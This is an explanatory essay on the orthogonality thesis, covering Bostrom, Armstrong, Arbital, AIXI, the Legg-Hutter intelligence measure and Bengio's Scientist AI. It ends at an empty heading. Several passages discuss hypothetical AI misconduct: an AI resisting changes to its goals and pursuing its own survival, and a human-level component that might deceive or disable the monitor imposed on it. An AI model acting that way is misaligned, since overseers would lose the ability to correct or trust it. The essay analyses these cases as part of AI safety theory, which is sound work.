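# Whether the nature of intelligence constrains an agent's goals

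## What it means for intelligence and goals to be independent

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave the best-known statement of it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of curing disease, counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi.

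The orthogonality thesis challenges the old hope that a machine intelligent enough to understand what is good would therefore do it. Some critics argue instead that intelligence, properly defined, includes an objective of its own, which would limit what a truly intelligent agent could want. Whether they are right depends partly on which claim they are denying, because people use "orthogonality" for at least three different claims.

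### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change this goal and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example is meant partly to be something nobody expects anyone to build. The reference entry *Paperclip Maximizer* explains that paperclips stir little emotion, whereas readers would react with approval or alarm to a machine bent on curing cancer or winning wars.

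The paperclip maximiser is an agent, meaning a system that selects actions by their expected effects. Stuart Armstrong's rough test for whether something has a goal, given in *General Purpose Intelligence*, is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream wherever you put it, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals.

This agent's final goal is paperclips, which it values for their own sake. Steel, money, electricity and its own survival are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it make paperclips. An outside observer can find it hard to tell the two kinds of goal apart. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. Most people file them, but hardly anyone would say that humans have a drive to do so. People file to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

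A convergent instrumental goal is one that serves a wide range of final goals, as filing taxes does for people with all sorts of aims. For artificial agents, Bostrom lists survival, protecting their final goals from alteration, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. So even on his view, knowing that an agent is highly intelligent helps us predict some of what it will do, but not what its final goals are.

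Theorists often write a final goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. For the paperclip maximiser the number can simply be the count of paperclips. To choose between plans, the agent multiplies the utility U of each possible outcome o by the probability P of that outcome under the plan π, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total:

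EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Suppose the agent can start bending wire today and make 1,000 paperclips for certain, or spend the year raising money for a factory, with an even chance of 10,000 paperclips and of none. The expected totals are 1,000 and 5,000, so it raises the money, even though it doesn't value money for its own sake. In this model, the agent's intelligence lies in how well it estimates P and searches through possible plans, while U specifies its goal. Someone could change U to count cured patients instead of paperclips without changing the rest of the agent. Armstrong points out that the orthogonality thesis is close to trivial for an agent built this way, but he adds that many possible agents, such as neural networks and human beings, do not have a separate component for the utility function.

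### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, hold that a fully rational being would also have sensible goals. Bostrom doesn't need to deny this, because his thesis concerns only skill at finding means. He chose this narrow definition because a system could fail every philosopher's test of reasonableness and still be very powerful, and anyone trying to forecast its behaviour would want to know about that power.

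He then asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. The axes are at right angles, which is what "orthogonal" means in geometry, and each point represents a logically possible agent.

Bostrom notes some possible exceptions to the independence of intelligence and goals. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, since these would take up too much memory. An agent may also only count as "having" a set of motivations if they connect properly with its decision processes, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not remain intelligent for very long.

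In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints weak. Lincoln Cannon objected at once, in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?* (2012), that at least two of them looked strong. Bostrom's later restatement left out the word "weak", as *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out, but drew the same conclusion.

Armstrong defends the thesis but says that it, "taken literally, is false," so he sets aside two kinds of goals. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. The second kind is too unwieldy for any agent to pursue, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. He also drops the lower end of Bostrom's graph, because one can always make an agent stupider,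 and gives up the idea that intelligence and goals "freely vary" in any dynamic sense. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

None of this applies to the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is short and has nothing to do with its own mind. But the mind that wants to be stupid can exist at a given moment and cannot last, which shows that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being stable. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) uses this point against the thesis in general, arguing that a state can exist within the space of possible minds but be unstable or have only an infinitesimal share of the probability. It also criticises the thesis's defenders for being far too relaxed about what "intelligence" and "minds" mean.

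### Possible, no harder to build, or unrelated in practice

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online reference article edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, states the first two readings most carefully.

On the weak reading, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. One possible design per goal is enough to make this true. Not every design has to accept every goal, so the weak reading is compatible with limited designs such as AIXI-tl, which Arbital mentions. This theoretical agent can only care about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and nobody could easily rework it to care about diamonds out in the world.

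On the strong reading, making such an agent is also no harder than pursuing its goal. Arbital illustrates this with aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for each paperclip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty in working out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would also remember to eat, keep the power on and do the necessary research. According to the argument, an agent that simply wants paperclips can therefore be at least as good at getting them as people who do it for the money. If the aliens instead paid for the number of apples on a table to be both odd and even at once, nobody could collect, and an agent that wanted this for its own sake would do no better. This doesn't contradict the strong reading, because the difficulty lies in the goal.

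A difficulty that comes from having a goal, rather than from achieving it, would count against the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a paperclip maximiser could keep its goal only if its designers crippled its capacity for reflection, so that it never noticed how pointless paperclips are. Workers hired by aliens to make paperclips would not need this defect, so they could be more intelligent than the maximiser. The strong reading of the thesis would then be false, and the weak reading would be in doubt too, because the defect would limit the maximiser's intelligence. Arbital accepts the same test for keeping a goal over time. If some goals turn out to be especially hard for an agent to preserve in itself or in its successors, that is evidence against the thesis and can't be excluded by definition.

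Statistical independence is a claim about the agents that actually arise. It holds if knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help you predict its goals. Formally, P(G | I) = P(G), meaning that the probability of a goal G is the same at every level of intelligence I. Neither of the other readings implies this. A chart of human height and weight also has its axes at right angles, and a short person of enormous weight is possible, but knowing a person's height still helps you predict their weight.

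Bostrom says in a footnote that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but that this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. He does not claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Arbital likewise sets aside the question of what a human researcher would want to build.

### How one reading turns into another

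In practice, people conflate these readings. Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, describes the pattern as a motte and bailey, in which a speaker makes a strong claim and, when challenged, retreats to a weaker one that is easier to defend. The weaker claim here is that almost any motivation could in theory accompany high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly. The more moderate of the two stronger claims Cooper identifies is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI and that caution is wise. The other is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship.

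The farther position matters because of what people build on it. If intelligence tells you nothing about goals, and the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny sliver of all possible goals, then it can seem that a superintelligence will almost certainly have goals outside the sliver. But this treats the goals of a future system as a random draw from the space of possible goals, and the weak reading says nothing about draws. If nearly all developers want human-compatible systems and turn out to be reasonably good at making them, most highly intelligent systems will be human-compatible, and the paperclip maximiser will be exactly as possible as it was before. (Even statistical independence would not deliver the gloomy conclusion unaided. It says that intelligence does not shift the odds among goals. It does not say that the odds are even.)

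Some of Cooper's evidence is textual. Armstrong first claims that certain agents "can exist". Later, when discussing the agents humans could build, he moves to what he calls a still weaker thesis, that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He probably means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. Cooper thinks the more natural reading is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motivations, which would be a much bolder claim. Cooper also points to a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom for the statement that an artificial intelligence's goals are "essentially arbitrary".

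In a very informal poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Cooper concedes that the samples are tiny and that some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical implication". The polls don't establish how common the confusion is, but the quotations show that it reached print, which is enough to justify distinguishing the readings.

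Cooper concludes that the thesis, properly understood, has almost no practical relevance. This seems too strong. The weak reading refutes the claim that a superintelligence must be benevolent, though not the claim that it is likely to be. Armstrong himself limits its use for designers to roughly this warning that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals.

Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by showing that some goals are unlikely and concluding that the thesis is false. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* avoids this. It grants that a genius paperclip maximiser is possible, and disputes only whether such a goal would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification.

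### The rival positions, and the argument from definition

That essay defends a version of the diagonality thesis, which holds that agents' final goals converge as their intelligence rises. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it argues that they converge on intelligence itself. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis is an intermediate position, which holds that rising intelligence changes an agent's values, because beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, but does not bring all agents to the same values. Both theses describe what tends to happen as agents become more capable, so either could be true even if a few strange exceptions were possible.

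A bolder argument starts from the meaning of the word:

1. To be intelligent is to maximise some quantity X.
2. So a highly intelligent agent is one that maximises X to a high degree.
3. So the final goal of a highly intelligent agent is X.

The best-developed candidate for X is the range of futures that remain open to the agent. A firm that holds cash in reserve and an animal that avoids dead ends both seem sensible because they keep their options open. If the argument works, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is a contradiction in terms, not merely improbable or hard to build. The argument therefore contradicts even the weak reading, which the more cautious critics accept.

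Arbital's reply to definitions of this sort is that an agent able to build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, can still build them even if someone defines "intelligent" to exclude it. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to show that the definition captures the ability that lets agents predict and plan, and that it was not chosen just to reach the conclusion.

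Even then, the step from 2 to 3 has to be justified. A paperclip maximiser with a long plan will also keep its options open, perhaps for millions of years, because energy, money and spare factories are useful for making paperclips. But eventually it will use them up, and when it melts down the last factory for wire, it gives up nearly all its remaining options. That could be the final move of an excellent plan, and so intelligent by Bostrom's definition, but it would be very unintelligent if intelligence just is keeping options open.

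## The case that any goal can be paired with high intelligence

The most direct way to defend the orthogonality thesis is to describe a very intelligent agent precisely and then change its goal. If the rest of the agent can stay the same, at least one kind of high intelligence is compatible with many goals.

### An ideal planner with a replaceable goal

The usual example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. It knows nothing about its surroundings at the start, so it treats every environment that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, simpler environments begin with exponentially higher probabilities. The starting weight of an environment ν is

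w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. Hypotheses gain weight when they predict AIXI's observations well and lose weight when they predict badly. AIXI then compares all the policies it could follow, a policy being a complete rule for what to do in any situation, and picks the one with the highest expected total reward across the hypotheses. By definition, no agent scores higher on a measure of intelligence that averages reward over all computable environments, with simple ones counting for more.

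Reward matters only when AIXI ranks the policies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace it at that point with a general utility function u:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × u(h)

This is the same expected-utility sum as before, except that the utility function scores h, a complete history of actions and observations, instead of a single outcome. Histories can be infinitely long, so the exact version uses an integral. The hypotheses, their weights and the search for the best policy stay the same. One special case is an agent that values surprise in itself and therefore explores.

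Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever u is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that a long enough initial stretch of a history determines its score as precisely as you like, so events in the remote future make very little difference. They also show that without continuity there may be no optimal policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it at step t earns 1 − 1/t. It gets 0.9 at step 10, 0.99 at step 100, and nothing if it never presses. Whichever step it picks, the next one would have been better, so it has no best policy. This is hardly a problem for the orthogonality thesis, because any agent with this goal would lack a best policy, and one that would settle for 0.99 can get it by pressing at step 100.

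A more awkward problem is that some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite time, and no algorithm can weed them all out. Replacing the goal therefore takes a little more than writing a new formula, because someone also has to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. One option is to treat the break as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead and assuming the worst possible continuation. The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t are multiplied by 1/2^t. If a break means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. If a break means ignorance, always choosing action 2 is better, at 4/3, because the environment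 has no reward below 1 and so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step.

AIXI is uncomputable, so none of this provides a program that anyone can run. For utility functions that a program can approximate from below, Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below, if it treats breaks as ignorance. Its estimates rise towards the correct value, but it can never determine how far off they still are. If breaks mean death and rewards can be negative, even this approximation can fail.

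To act well, AIXI needs sensible starting weights as well as a powerful search. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which the agent is nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent may never test this belief, and so may never learn to act well.

Wyeth and Hutter's result is also limited to goals about the agent's own history of actions and observations, because that is what the utility function scores. An agent that "wants paperclips" in this sense wants a history that looks rich in paperclips. If it could feed its own camera a convincing film of paperclips, the film would score as well as real paperclips. The result covers a very large family of goals, but it does not by itself produce the paperclip maximiser of the thought experiment.

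Within these limits, the construction supports the weak reading of the thesis, that such agents can exist. For ideal agents, it also partly supports the strong reading, because changing u does not make the search rule any more complicated. But ideal agents have unlimited computation. Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, objects that arguing from them avoids the question by assuming extreme intelligence from the start, when every real agent has to take shortcuts. Arbital argues that anyone who thinks only benevolent agents are possible in practice has to explain why researchers could find efficient shortcuts for working out which policies protect sentient life, but none for working out which policies produce paperclips. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects all AIs to become benevolent, but less of one to Taylor, who claims only that shortcuts would entangle goals with beliefs.

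### From ideal agents to agents people could build

Armstrong tries to move from AIXI to real machines in three steps. He starts with agents that could exist in theory, then turns to human-level AIs that people could build, and then to superintelligences that people could build directly or indirectly. His early draft asserted that AIXI's methods work for any utility function. The published paper mentions only reward signals, and Wyeth and Hutter have since worked out some of what the draft assumed.

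To show that an intelligent agent with some goal G could exist in our universe, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like super-agent that has goal G and unlimited resources, and that must design an AI that obeys the laws of physics and pursues G as effectively as possible. Such a super-agent is impossible, but Armstrong argues that this doesn't matter as long as the AI it designs is possible. However, the thought experiment does not establish how good the best physically possible design would be. Someone who suspects that G would handicap any physical mind will expect that design to be mediocre.

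Armstrong replies by spelling out what people with this suspicion must believe. They must hold that no efficient real-world algorithm has goal G, so a human society would fail to design one even if it had a million years and vast resources, and a powerful being threatened to destroy it for failing. They must also hold that no pattern of reinforcement could train such an agent and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Even a rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so, because the society itself would then be an efficient algorithm with goal G. Armstrong admits that most of these claims only show how strong the first one is. The claim about a motivated society is the most useful, since we know something about what societies can do when they try.

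For human-level AI, Armstrong begins with the range of goals found among humans, who include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If engineers can build a human-level AI, for instance by copying a particular brain into software, they can presumably build one with any goal that some human has had. They could then alter these goals, an idea Armstrong calls more speculative. For example, they could take a mind like that of a charity worker devoted to saving the lives of distant strangers and replace "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips".

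Armstrong also points out that people with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and that the gun does not change their intelligence. An engineer could therefore build a similar threat into an AI. A simple component would measure progress towards G and punish or erase a human-level component if progress stalled. The human-level component would want above all to survive, so the whole system would work towards G even though its most intelligent part didn't care about G. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the human-level component has every reason to deceive or disable the simple one, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to succeed. Armstrong expects a humanlike component to adopt the imposed goal eventually, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but other kinds of mind might not.

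He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for superintelligence. The first, which he calls incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. The second, which he calls convergence, is that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to happen even if designers knew about it and actively tried to prevent it. And if designers reliably miss the goals they aim for, it is unclear why their mistakes should all lead to the same small set.

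His best argument at this stage uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle about the results of different actions and pick whichever serves G best, so the two together would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. The human-level AI could also ask for plans it couldn't think of itself. If G were to make paperclips, for example, it could ask which plan would lead to the most paperclips, which is also a question about the world.

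Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis for superintelligences must accept all of the following:

1. For some goal G, an entity with goal G can build a superintelligence but cannot build one that shares G, even though a superintelligence with goal G could exist.
2. G cannot arise by accident, and errors in design do not much widen the range of possible goals.
3. Nobody can build oracles or general-purpose planners, or put a superintelligence's planning ability to another use.
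4. A superintelligence will always trick its overseers, however careful they are.
5. People can write an algorithm that takes certain actions if it will keep running afterwards, but cannot write one that takes the same actions if it will then be switched off.
6. An AI will always come to care about things in the real world for their own sake.
7. No trick that anyone could think of would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

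The items on this list vary in strength. Many people who accept the orthogonality thesis would also agree that a superintelligence could trick any overseer, and Armstrong concedes that his argument from oversight fails if an AI could fool any group of human-level minds. In the switching-off example, a benevolent AI agrees to pursue G for a day in return for a later reward, and is then replaced by a fresh copy before the reward is due. This might work, but it depends heavily on the setup. Denying that oracles are possible is a much bigger commitment, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions. Armstrong also says that his case works better against convergence than against incompleteness, since it is more plausible that a few kinds of goal are out of reach.

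These arguments go beyond the weak reading because they concern agents that people could build. They do not establish the strong reading, because building an AI out of an oracle and a human-level partner might be much harder than achieving the goal itself. Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely for buildable agents but do not prove it.

Armstrong comes closest to the statistical reading in his opening remarks on scientists. He notes that Darwin was very humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun was amoral, Newton was vindictive, and a few scientists did evil things. He takes this as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics. But his evidence is a handful of famous people, all with broadly similar human brains, and these examples are compatible with a modest correlation between intelligence and ethics.

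### Working for pay and working for love

The aliens who pay for paperclips offer a simpler route to the strong reading. A worker who accepts Arbital's offer has to answer two questions. How many paperclips would result from a given policy? And which policies give a high answer? An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer exactly the same questions. If N is the number of paperclips and w is the payment for each, the two agents rank policies by

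paid: w × E[N | π]

unpaid: E[N | π]

where E[N | π] is the expected number of paperclips under policy π. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change which policy comes first, so one calculation serves both agents.

This argument assumes that the payment outweighs everything else the worker wants. A worker who also values free time will rank some policies differently. Arbital's version therefore raises the payment to a galaxy's worth of resources per paperclip. Taylor would move the payment to the far future, and perhaps to another universe, so that believing in it works more like having a final goal. Taylor largely accepts the argument with these changes, but takes it as evidence that beliefs and values can substitute for each other.

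A capable paperclip maximiser would study physics for as long as doing so helped it make paperclips. A common objection is that it would lack curiosity, look only at paperclips, and so never discover electromagnetism, whereas a more curious agent would. But anyone who raises this objection has noticed that studying electromagnetism is a better way to make paperclips, and an equally capable maximiser would notice it too.

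The payment case works well against the claim that some goals are too silly for a clever planner, but it is weaker at explaining how clever planners arise. The worker starts with a human mind, which grew up wanting food, company and approval, and learned science along the way. The case shows that such a mind can start pursuing paperclips without becoming stupid. A creature that had only ever wanted paperclips would have had to become intelligent some other way.

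### Minds that refuse an argument

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument can persuade every possible mind. He is replying to people who expect a superintelligence to give up making paperclips because it would come across a decisive argument for doing so. He first points out that about two to the trillionth power possible minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

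Yudkowsky also argues from physics. Minds are physical systems, so if one responds to an argument by doing X, there ought to be another that responds by doing Y. Suppose a transistor in some mind puts out +3 volts when the mind agrees with an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, through which a little grey man climbs to set the output to −3 volts instead. The second mind does not agree, and it breaks no laws of physics. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who insists that the argument must still persuade this mind is imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the code and overrules it when the code is unreasonable.

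This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that moral truths move every mind that hears them. But it applies to much more than goals, which is a problem when it is used to support orthogonality. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) extends it to mathematics and science. For any proof, there is a possible mind that rejects it. Nobody concludes from this that high intelligence is compatible with any set of beliefs about arithmetic, since a mind that got enough arithmetic wrong would be bad at planning.

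Yudkowsky's own example of a barrel of balls has the same feature. After drawing four red balls and one white, an observer who follows a standard rule gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another observer can start from different assumptions, update just as correctly, and arrive at 2/7. Both observers are possible minds, but if most barrels that give four reds in five draws contain mostly red balls, the second will lose a lot of bets.

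Taylor makes the corresponding point about goals, that changing how an agent responds can easily change how intelligent it is. If an engineer adds a reflex that makes the agent dig a ditch and fill it in again whenever it hears a certain argument, the modified agent is possible, but it wastes its time. In Taylor's small formal example, an agent begins in a state from which it can go left or right, and it stays wherever it goes. It assigns a value to each state, and to be consistent it must value the starting state as highly as the better of the two destinations. If left is worth 3 and right is worth 5, the start must be worth 5. Changing only the start to 0 makes the agent's values inconsistent, but changing both left and the start to 9 produces a consistent agent with a different goal.

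Some changes to an agent damage it instead of giving it a new goal. The trapdoor shows that a mind with a different response can exist, but orthogonality requires that mind to be equally intelligent. Finding changes that preserve intelligence takes extra work, possibly a great deal in complicated agents. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports the weak reading only when combined with an example like AIXI or the payment case, where intelligence clearly stays the same. Taylor likewise treats the size of the space of minds as evidence about what is possible, and so as more relevant to the weak reading than to the strong one.

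### Understanding without a goal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system could understand the world perfectly without wanting anything, which would mean that intelligence does not bring a goal with it. They divide agency into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. A goal-directed agent, in their account, "breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one environmental outcome to another". For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing, but its designers could have made it prefer losing.

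Pure prediction is different, they argue, because the best answer depends only on the evidence. Consider a system that earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually happened. If rain has a 70% chance and the system forecasts a probability q, its expected score is

0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.7. Reporting the evidence honestly is the best the system can do, and it has no reason to favour rain or sunshine. Now suppose the designers count correct forecasts of rain twice. The best forecast rises to about 82%, because they have favoured one outcome over the other. Bengio and colleagues regard this second system as having a preference. They say that a goal always involves an "(arbitrary) choice" between the goal and its opposite, and that nothing in the evidence makes this choice for you.

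"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes a Scientist AI, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goals. The paper warns that a user could turn this system into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. That risk is also an argument for orthogonality, because the same knowledge would serve a user who wanted medicines and a user who wanted weapons. A Scientist AI would be very similar to the oracle in Armstrong's argument.

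Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal more formally. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about, and they try to secure this by never letting the real-world effects of a prediction influence training. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training does not steer towards them. The design still needs a working method for sorting facts from people's claims in its training data. The guarantees cover goals that arise within the predictor, but do not stop anyone from using it as part of an agent.

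A critic could answer that prediction does have a goal, which is accuracy. Bengio and colleagues would say that a system can be accurate however the world turns out. That is true of a system that only reports probabilities on fixed data, but less clearly true of one that must decide which experiments to run or how to use limited computing time. The researchers want their system to help design experiments, and they put any agency this requires into separate, inspectable code. So the argument gives good support to the weak reading and to the idea that knowledge does not fully determine goals. Only a working system could settle how much of a superintelligence's ability can be separated from choosing and acting.

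### What remains open

None of these arguments shows that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, and some of the same authors give reasons to doubt that they are. Bengio and colleagues think that models trained to imitate human writing plausibly pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Such a model would get much of its knowledge and some of its goals from the same text, so the two would tend to be correlated. That correlation doesn't rule out any of the strange pairings that Armstrong describes.

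The arguments also barely cover how agents change. A designer might build a paperclip maximiser that then loses a competition with other agents or changes its own goal while improving itself.

Finally, all these arguments use "intelligence" in roughly Bostrom's sense. Someone who defines intelligence as maximising a particular quantity can accept Wyeth and Hutter's theorems and the oracle, and still deny that a machine that aims to make paperclips is intelligent.

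## How measures of intelligence build in an objective

The best-known formula for intelligence contains an objective, which Legg and Hutter (2007) introduced when they turned their verbal definition into mathematics. In *Universal Intelligence*, they looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This wording fits Bostrom's thesis well because it doesn't specify the goals. Legg and Hutter note that people's goals vary, and one psychologist they quote, R. J. Sternberg, mentions people who want good grades and others who want to be very good basketball players.

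### From a definition to a formula

To test how well an agent achieves a goal, a tester first has to give it the goal. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. Explaining the goal in words would require the agent to understand language, which even clever animals mostly don't. So they used rewards, as animal trainers do. The environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, that indicates how good its current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. They write that "in a sense its goal is fixed", but they don't find this very limiting, because anything can trigger the reward, such as winning a game, solving a puzzle or correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads.

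The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over environments, and μ stands for one of them. An environment determines what the agent observes after each action and how much reward it gets. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, as long as the total reward it gives never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simpler environments count for more, and AIXI weights its starting hypotheses in the same way.

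Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. A simple explanation can still be wrong. In one of their examples, a questioner gives you $10 each time you answer "yes", but shoots you the thirteenth time. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, and averaging over many environments stops such bad luck from dominating the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for these weights.

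The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores low because it can only play chess, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would score higher. Planning ahead raises the score. In one test environment, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a playground slide, nothing for climbing, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, while one that considers the next two will climb.

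### Scoring a paperclip maximiser

Suppose there were only three environments: a maze, a card game and a paperclip factory, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so a perfect agent would score 0.875. The maze pays for finding the exit, the card game for winning, and the factory for making paperclips. A capable reward seeker earns 0.9 in each:

1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.7875

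An equally skilled paperclip maximiser spends its time in the maze looking for wire and bends the corners of the cards. It earns 0.1 in the maze, 0.1 in the card game and 0.9 in the factory:

1/2 × 0.1 + 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.1875

Now replace reward with the share of all possible paperclips that each agent makes. If the maximiser achieves 0.9 everywhere, while the reward seeker makes few paperclips except in the factory, where they pay, the two scores can simply swap. Neither agent has become more or less able. (A clever maximiser would collect reward if it could trade it for wire, but only for as long as the trade was worthwhile.)

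The Legg-Hutter measure defines intelligence by a fixed objective, a single quantity that every intelligent system is said to maximise. This objective is unusually flexible because the measure sums an agent's performance across environments that reward making paperclips, making staples, and every other task whose rewards a computer can calculate. Anyone who owned a high-scoring agent and controlled its reward could put it to work on paperclips. However, an agent gets no credit for pursuing a final goal of its own regardless of the reward.

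Legg and Hutter saw part of this problem. In their replies to critics, they accept that rewards arise inside the agent rather than coming from the universe, as pain does when a person touches something hot. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. They made this system part of the environment for simplicity, and because an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum. A separate goal system would make the goal a visible part of the model, which a theorist could replace without changing the agent or the environment.

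*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, still uses the measure informally to describe superintelligence. The paper defines an environment as a set of dynamics plus a reward function. For readers who think "all computable tasks" is too broad, it suggests favouring tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the score more relevant to people, but it would also build human objectives into the definition.

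*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to allow negative rewards, or punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An environment's complexity depends on the programming language used to describe it (the reference machine), and Alexander and Hutter show how to choose one that makes each environment exactly as complex as its mirror image. An agent that ignores the reward signal then scores exactly 0, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other's score.

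This last result looks odd if the score is supposed to measure ability, since getting every question wrong on a true-or-false test takes as much knowledge as getting every question right. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could ignore the minus sign and assume that the agent wanted punishment, which they say would fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better. They treat both versions as valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the unsigned score measuring the ability to push reward consistently in either direction. But a paperclip maximiser that takes no notice of reward scores 0 on both.

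The choice of reference machine can also change the ranking. If a different language made the paperclip factory the simplest of the three environments above, with weight 1/2, and gave the maze 1/4 and the card game 1/8, the maximiser's score would rise from 0.1875 to 0.4875 while the reward seeker's stayed the same. Legg and Hutter expected such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that in the worst case the choice of language can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the top score, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the bottom. They weight the environments by a dogmatic prior, which makes any departure from a chosen policy ruinous. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective without a natural reference machine, which nobody has found.

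### Leaving the goal open

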